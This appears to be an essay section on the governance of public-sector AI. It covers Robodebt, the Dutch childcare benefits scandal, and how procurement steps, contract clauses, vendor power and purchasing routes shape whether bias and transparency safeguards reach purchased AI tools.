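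Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that safeguards and adoption can go together. It reports more high-impact uses than any other agency, and it documented its safeguards by the deadline. However, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory gave less detail about protecting veterans than the previous one. Its updated entries are also self-reported.

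### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two of the best-known failures of automated government ended without any AI-specific rule. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would be treated as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing. She would therefore appear to owe money, and the government would leave it to her to prove otherwise.

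Robodebt fits the incentive argument closely. Ministers expected savings of more than A$1 billion, and officials went ahead although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method lacked a legal basis. The people affected were poor and often could not find old payslips. Legal aid lawyers challenged one woman's debt in the Federal Court, which declared it invalid in November 2019. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

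In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that many repay everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. The highest administrative court accepted these all-or-nothing demands until 2019. One of the tax authority's risk models treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. Journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

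Ordinary law and public pressure can therefore enforce values that no AI rule protects. They may also cover more systems than AI rules do, since Robodebt applied a simple formula and would probably not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. But in both countries enforcement took years, and many families had lost savings or homes by then.

Public pressure can also work quickly. Liberty recalls the algorithm that lowered English pupils' exam grades in 2020, partly because of their schools' past results. Ministers abandoned those grades within a week. The pupils had all received their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. People who received Robodebt letters, by contrast, dealt with them alone and often could not check the calculation. Transparency rules may therefore do more for enforcement than their lack of penalties suggests, because they help people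 discover that others have the same problem.

Scandals do not reliably change incentives. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that three years after the Robodebt royal commission reported, the department behind Australia's home-care assessment tool had still not complied with two of the commission's recommendations.

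## Procurement as an explanation

Most public bodies buy their AI instead of building it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. Unless a law requires a safeguard or the vendor includes it unprompted, a government's promise affects a purchased system only if somebody asks for the safeguard, gives it weight when comparing bids, writes it into the contract and checks that it works. A hospital with enough money and well-meaning managers can still end up with an unfair tool if its buyers skip one of these steps.

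### How a purchase can lose a promise

Suppose a health ministry has promised that AI will be "explainable and free of bias", and a hospital sets out to buy a triage tool.

| Step | What the hospital does | How the promise can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Decides what problem to solve | Managers want shorter queues and do not ask which patients wait too long |
| Market research | Finds out what vendors sell | Staff rely on sales demonstrations, which leave out the tool's errors |
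| Specification | Lists what the tool must do | The list covers security in detail but gives no measure of fairness |
| Tender | Invites and scores bids | Fairness earns so few points that it cannot change the result |
| Contract | Agrees binding terms | The hospital signs the vendor's standard terms, with no right to test the tool |
| Acceptance | Checks the tool before paying | IT staff confirm that it runs, but nobody compares groups of patients |
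| Monitoring | Follows the tool in use | The vendor updates the model and nobody repeats the tests |
| Renewal | Extends, renegotiates or leaves | Moving the data elsewhere would cost too much, so the old terms continue |

The US cities had problems at several of these steps. Their usual criteria for software were security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. A buyer who uses only these criteria assumes that the program works as designed, and has no reason to ask how often an AI system is wrong. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system, and several employees regretted the terms after harm appeared. One contract limited the city to five support calls.

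The order of the steps matters too, as when South Korea's education ministry invited AI textbooks before giving publishers the key technical standards.

Even a criterion that buyers score may have no effect on which vendor they choose. If fairness carries 5 points out of 100, a vendor with no evidence of fairness loses at most 5 points and can make them up with a slightly lower price. A pass-or-fail requirement would exclude that vendor, provided that another bidder could meet it. Low weighting may be one reason equity seldom changed the choice of chest X-ray tools in England.

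Buyers easily neglect the steps that follow a purchase because they already have the product. HTN's *NHSE shares learnings on evaluations of AI design, development and deployment* (2024) reports that some evaluators of NHS AI projects planned extra analyses relevant to health inequalities but did not consistently carry them out.

### Replacing a clause that nobody can enforce

A hospital might simply copy the ministry's promise into its contract:

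> The supplier will ensure that the tool is explainable and free of bias.

This clause is nearly useless. It does not say which measure of fairness applies, and it names no groups, test data, date or penalty, so the hospital's lawyers would struggle to prove a breach. A testable version could read:

> 1. Before accepting the tool, and every six months afterwards, the hospital will test it on its own past patients' records, which the supplier must not have seen. Doctors who have not seen the tool's results will decide which of these patients needed urgent care.
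> 2. The tool must flag at least 90% of urgent patients in each group listed in the annex, and the rates for any two groups must not differ by more than five percentage points. It must flag no more than 15% of non-urgent patients.
> 3. Each group in the test must include at least 500 urgent patients.
> 4. Beside each result, the tool must show the nurse which symptoms and vital signs counted most towards it. If a patient asks, the supplier must help the hospital explain her result in plain English within ten working days.
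> 5. If the tool fails a test, the hospital may switch it off and stop paying until it passes. If it still has not passed after 60 days, the hospital may end the contract without charge.

The limit on how many non-urgent patients the tool may flag is necessary because a tool that flagged everybody would otherwise pass. The minimum group size protects both sides from chance results. If the tool finds 90% of urgent cases in two groups, but the test includes only 50 urgent patients from each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 12 points. With 500 from each, the gap would rarely exceed 4 points.

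Few hospitals have records of 500 urgent patients who speak a particular minority language, so several may have to pool their data. The tests also take up doctors' time, which the hospital needs to budget for before it signs. The ministry left the meaning of fairness open, and the clause defines it as finding urgent cases equally well in each group, while allowing false alarms to differ between groups.

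The law firm Trowers & Hamlins' *Governance of AI in the Public Sector* recommends similar terms: bias tests before deployment and at set intervals, repairs when the tests find bias, and a right to audit. It says the tests should cover all nine characteristics that British equality law protects, such as sex, race and disability. Language is not one of the nine, so a hospital that tested only for those could miss bias against patients who describe their symptoms in fewer words.

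Vendors may object that such details are proprietary. The law firm answers that buyers need to know which factors a system considers and how it weighs them, but the vendor can keep its code secret. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements or inspect sensitive material in a secure room. The firm sells advice on contracts, so it has an interest in longer ones, but these arrangements do answer much of the objection.

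### Routes that avoid scrutiny

A good contract clause can't protect anyone if the purchase skips the stage when a lawyer would add it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal tender. Their evidence is nineteen interviews, mostly in larger cities, which can show that cities use routes other than formal tender but not how much AI they acquire through each.

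Free products are the simplest route. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". In Britain, some of its pandemic contracts started at £1, according to The Cloud Community's *Palantir and the UK's digital architecture*. A public body has little reason to hold a competition for a free product, but staff may depend on it by the time the vendor asks for a real price.

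Purchases below a certain value are also exempt from tender. In some US cities, an employee can buy a cheap AI subscription with a government payment card without telling anyone. One procurement director explained that the thresholds are meant to "triage risk" by price. Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool can do, although the approach makes sense for buses or computers. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that had no proper way to obtain people's consent and could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Another city stopped cheap and free tools from bypassing scrutiny by sending every deal with a vendor, including donations, through a central review.

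Buying without competition is often reasonable. In January 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, used a below-threshold contract to commission research on its own ethical use of AI. Find Tender's *Ethical and Effective Adoption and Governance of AI Use at NICE* gives the value as £40,000. A full tender for two months of social research could have cost a large part of that sum. The better remedy is to scrutinise a tool according to its possible effect on people instead of its price.

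Framework agreements are more common for AI than for other purchases. The organiser of a framework vets a group of suppliers in advance, and public bodies then buy from that group. In the *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), from the contract-data company Tussell, just over a third of AI contracts since 2018 came through frameworks, compared with about a quarter of all public contracts. The vetting provides some scrutiny, but it does not test a company's tool on a particular hospital's patients. US cities can similarly "piggyback" on another government's contract. They often do so without renegotiating it, and so inherit its safeguards and any gaps in them.

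Vendors can also add AI to software already under contract, without any new purchase. Six of the city employees described trouble disabling AI features in software their city needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. A hospital could also replace a video-call service, but not its patient records system.

### Bargaining power

Britain's public-sector AI market looks highly concentrated, though less so than Lyu and colleagues suggest. Using Tussell's data from November 2025, they report that Microsoft had won more than £1 billion in public AI contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier. By October 2026 the ratio had fallen to about one and a half, with Microsoft at £1.03 billion and Palantir at £670 million. Lyu and colleagues also write that Microsoft's total far exceeded the rest of the market combined, which cannot be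 right. According to Think Digital Partners' *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (September 2025), a single Microsoft contract made up just under a third of the £3.45 billion total. Microsoft's share of the latest total, £5.2 billion, is about a fifth.

Nearly all of Microsoft's total comes from one contract, for a supercomputer at the Met Office, the national weather service, so the total is weak evidence about the choices open to a council or a hospital. Tussell finds AI contracts by searching for keywords in their titles and descriptions, and may miss an AI assistant that comes with ordinary office software. Microsoft's influence over councils could therefore be much greater than its AI contracts suggest.

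The councils' own accounts are better evidence of weak bargaining power. One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described a "very small number of specialist providers" that want to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. Another said councils are "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" when they ask for changes. The shortage of specialist suppliers for services such as special educational needs matters more to councils' bargaining power than who built the weather service's supercomputer.

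US city employees reported that vendors refused outright to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. Many cited intellectual property. Some vendors were more helpful. A drone company, for example, disclosed its system's limits, so the city could avoid using it where accuracy was low. The researchers did not interview vendors, who might have given other reasons for refusing.

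Vendors' answers do not help buyers who cannot interpret them. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but did not know what value was good enough. Vendors also tested their systems on their own private datasets, so cities could not compare the results.

British councils have plenty of guidance on buying AI but little agreement on how to apply it. *Buying AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) reviewed the relevant guidance and law and concluded that councils face "unclear, overlapping and sometimes conflicting guidance", Local Government Lawyer reports. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), also from the institute, examined how local government buys AI. Its reported findings include a lack of agreed contract terms and of any standard way to weigh value for money against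 transparency or social benefit (UKAuthority, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for national taskforce for local government AI procurement*). Two councils could therefore follow the same guidance and choose different tools from the same bids.

Some of the weakness comes from the buyers. Lyu and colleagues found that councils buy AI partly because they fear falling behind. A vendor who knows that a council is determined to buy has little reason to accept demanding contract terms.

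### What outsiders can learn about a deal

Patients and campaigners cannot challenge a missing clause in a contract they cannot see. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in May 2026, argues that there is little public information on how government AI tools protect people's data. Officials at Britain's science ministry told the group that they regard their partnerships with AI companies as "collaborations", not "procurement", because they want to expand the tools instead of using them off the shelf. The ministry has signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such deals may produce no tender notice or list of competing bids for outsiders to examine.

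The article consists mostly of questions, and Privacy International presents it as a call for vigilance more than a catalogue of bad practice. Parts of it describe the situation in September 2025. It is therefore often unknown whether the contracts contain safeguards.

Other evidence supports the complaint about secrecy. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked for the total value of AI contracts that departments had awarded since July 2024, and the share that went to British firms. The minister replied by pointing to the websites where the government publishes contracts above £12,000 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Anyone can look up a contract there, but a private company, Tussell, had to add them up. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2019) found that only about a quarter of 40 public authorities would or could share records of how they had chosen off-the-shelf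 digital products.

Scrutiny can make a difference before a contract is final. In May 2026, London's City Hall objected to a police contract with Palantir for software to support criminal investigations. *UK digital procurement roundup May 2026* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that City Hall questioned the market testing and whether the police had properly considered other suppliers. These objections concerned competition, not bias, but a body with similar powers could ask for a bias audit at the same stage.

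### How well the remedies work

Most of the proposed remedies are documents or organisations, and their effects are harder to confirm than their existence. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in a 2026 report that the UK government lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public buyers a ready-made set of terms. The supplier must test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's own setting. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse a result. These terms are far better than a bare promise of fairness, but they have three weaknesses:

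- The supplier must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the actual figures go in an annex. A buyer who fills it in vaguely is back where it started.
- The supplier judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable.
- Help with explaining individual decisions, or with assessing effects on fundamental rights, is optional.

IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* confirms that the clauses are voluntary. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises them for relying on duties taken from the EU's AI Act. A contract that mainly repeats the law gives a buyer little new protection, although the clauses may provide some of the law's protection earlier while the Act's main duties are delayed.

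In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules on how US federal agencies buy AI. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. They must also guard against lock-in, where an agency depends on a vendor so heavily that leaving costs too much. The rules do not bind cities, and they apply to new purchases from autumn 2025, so older contracts may lack these protections.

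US cities have written their own terms through the Government AI Coalition, a network of local governments. Its fact sheet contains questions for vendors about training data, test conditions and fairness, and its standard agreement lets buyers audit performance. Cities in Johnson and colleagues' study mostly adopted the parts they considered most important. The results were mixed, because many vendors refused to complete the fact sheet and the templates did not apply to cheap or free products.

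Checklists have the same limit, because they can help an inexperienced buyer ask better questions but can't make a vendor answer them. Britain's Local Government Association offers councils a checklist to use before they buy AI. The NHS's *Shaping safer AI adoption* describes another that helps health and care providers identify the possible harms of a specific tool and the controls they already have.

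NICE goes further by testing generative AI tools before relying on them. *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE* describes automated tests that NICE runs separately from its working systems. After an outside review, NICE added more detail on accountability and on the use of a holdout dataset, meaning examples that developers keep back so that they cannot tune the tool to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study with NICE, published in September 2026, explores what a public body needs in order to adopt, evaluate and govern AI ethically. The study concentrates on tools for internal work, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Care and consideration* (2026). Its lessons may therefore be more useful to a council that wants to summarise documents than to a hospital buying a triage tool. NICE also has more experience of judging evidence than most buyers.

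Shared purchasing could bring such skills to smaller bodies. One team could write a testable clause for a hundred hospitals and pool enough records to test for bias in small groups of patients. A vendor would also find it harder to refuse a hundred customers than one. But any gap in a shared contract would affect all of them. *Public sector AI procurement hits record high* (2026), from the university purchasing consortium SUPC, reports that SUPC's frameworks carried the highest share of spending on AI. This is evidence that the frameworks are popular, but it doesn't show that they provide better safeguards.

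The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a national taskforce in 2024 to help councils buy AI. The UK's 2026 Autumn Budget instead set aside £35 million for GovAI, which will help departments develop and buy AI. In *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons before jumping in*, Sanchez-Graells says local authorities are in a uniquely difficult position, so support limited to departments would miss the buyers who need it most.

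Public bodies can avoid some of these problems by building their own tools. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that councils' own tools usually fit local needs better, but that some councils lack the capacity to make them. *The People Factor* reports that Assist, a central government tool that helps officials write public communications, had reached more than 200 organisations by May 2025. That figure shows that a government can build a popular tool, but it doesn't measure whether the tool is fair. Building tools in-house may not end dependence on vendors. Consult, which the British government built to sort responses to public consultations, still runs on an OpenAI model.

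### Whether procurement only passes on priorities

Sceptics can accept that contracts are often weak and still doubt that procurement explains much of the gap. Buyers ask for what their superiors want. If a minister wants speed and savings, a hospital will score bids on speed and savings, and a better contract template will make no difference. Weak contracts would then be the result of weak incentives, which ministers would have to change.

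The US interviews suggest that purchasing rules also affect which safeguards staff with the same concerns can obtain. In one city, policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, the IT director refused to buy. Reviewers in other cities also found that vendors fell short of the city's standards, but the reviewers lacked the authority to stop the purchases, and many went ahead.

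This supports only part of the reply. A city that makes reviews compulsory probably already worries more about AI, so its priorities may explain both the rule and the refusal. Johnson and colleagues also found that cities with existing privacy programmes or surveillance laws asked vendors different questions from cities without them, which fits the sceptics' view. They compared purchasing processes, not the same product under different contracts. Their evidence is clearer on the importance of being able to reject a vendor than on the value of any particular clause.

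Researchers could test this better by following hospitals that bought the same triage tool on different terms and comparing what the vendor disclosed, whether anyone audited the tool for bias and whether the vendor corrected the faults. If hospitals with similar budgets and managers got different safeguards, and the differences matched their contracts, that would suggest procurement has an effect of its own.

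Procurement cannot explain every gap. A stricter supplier contract, for example, would not have stopped Australia's government from removing the override in home-care assessments.
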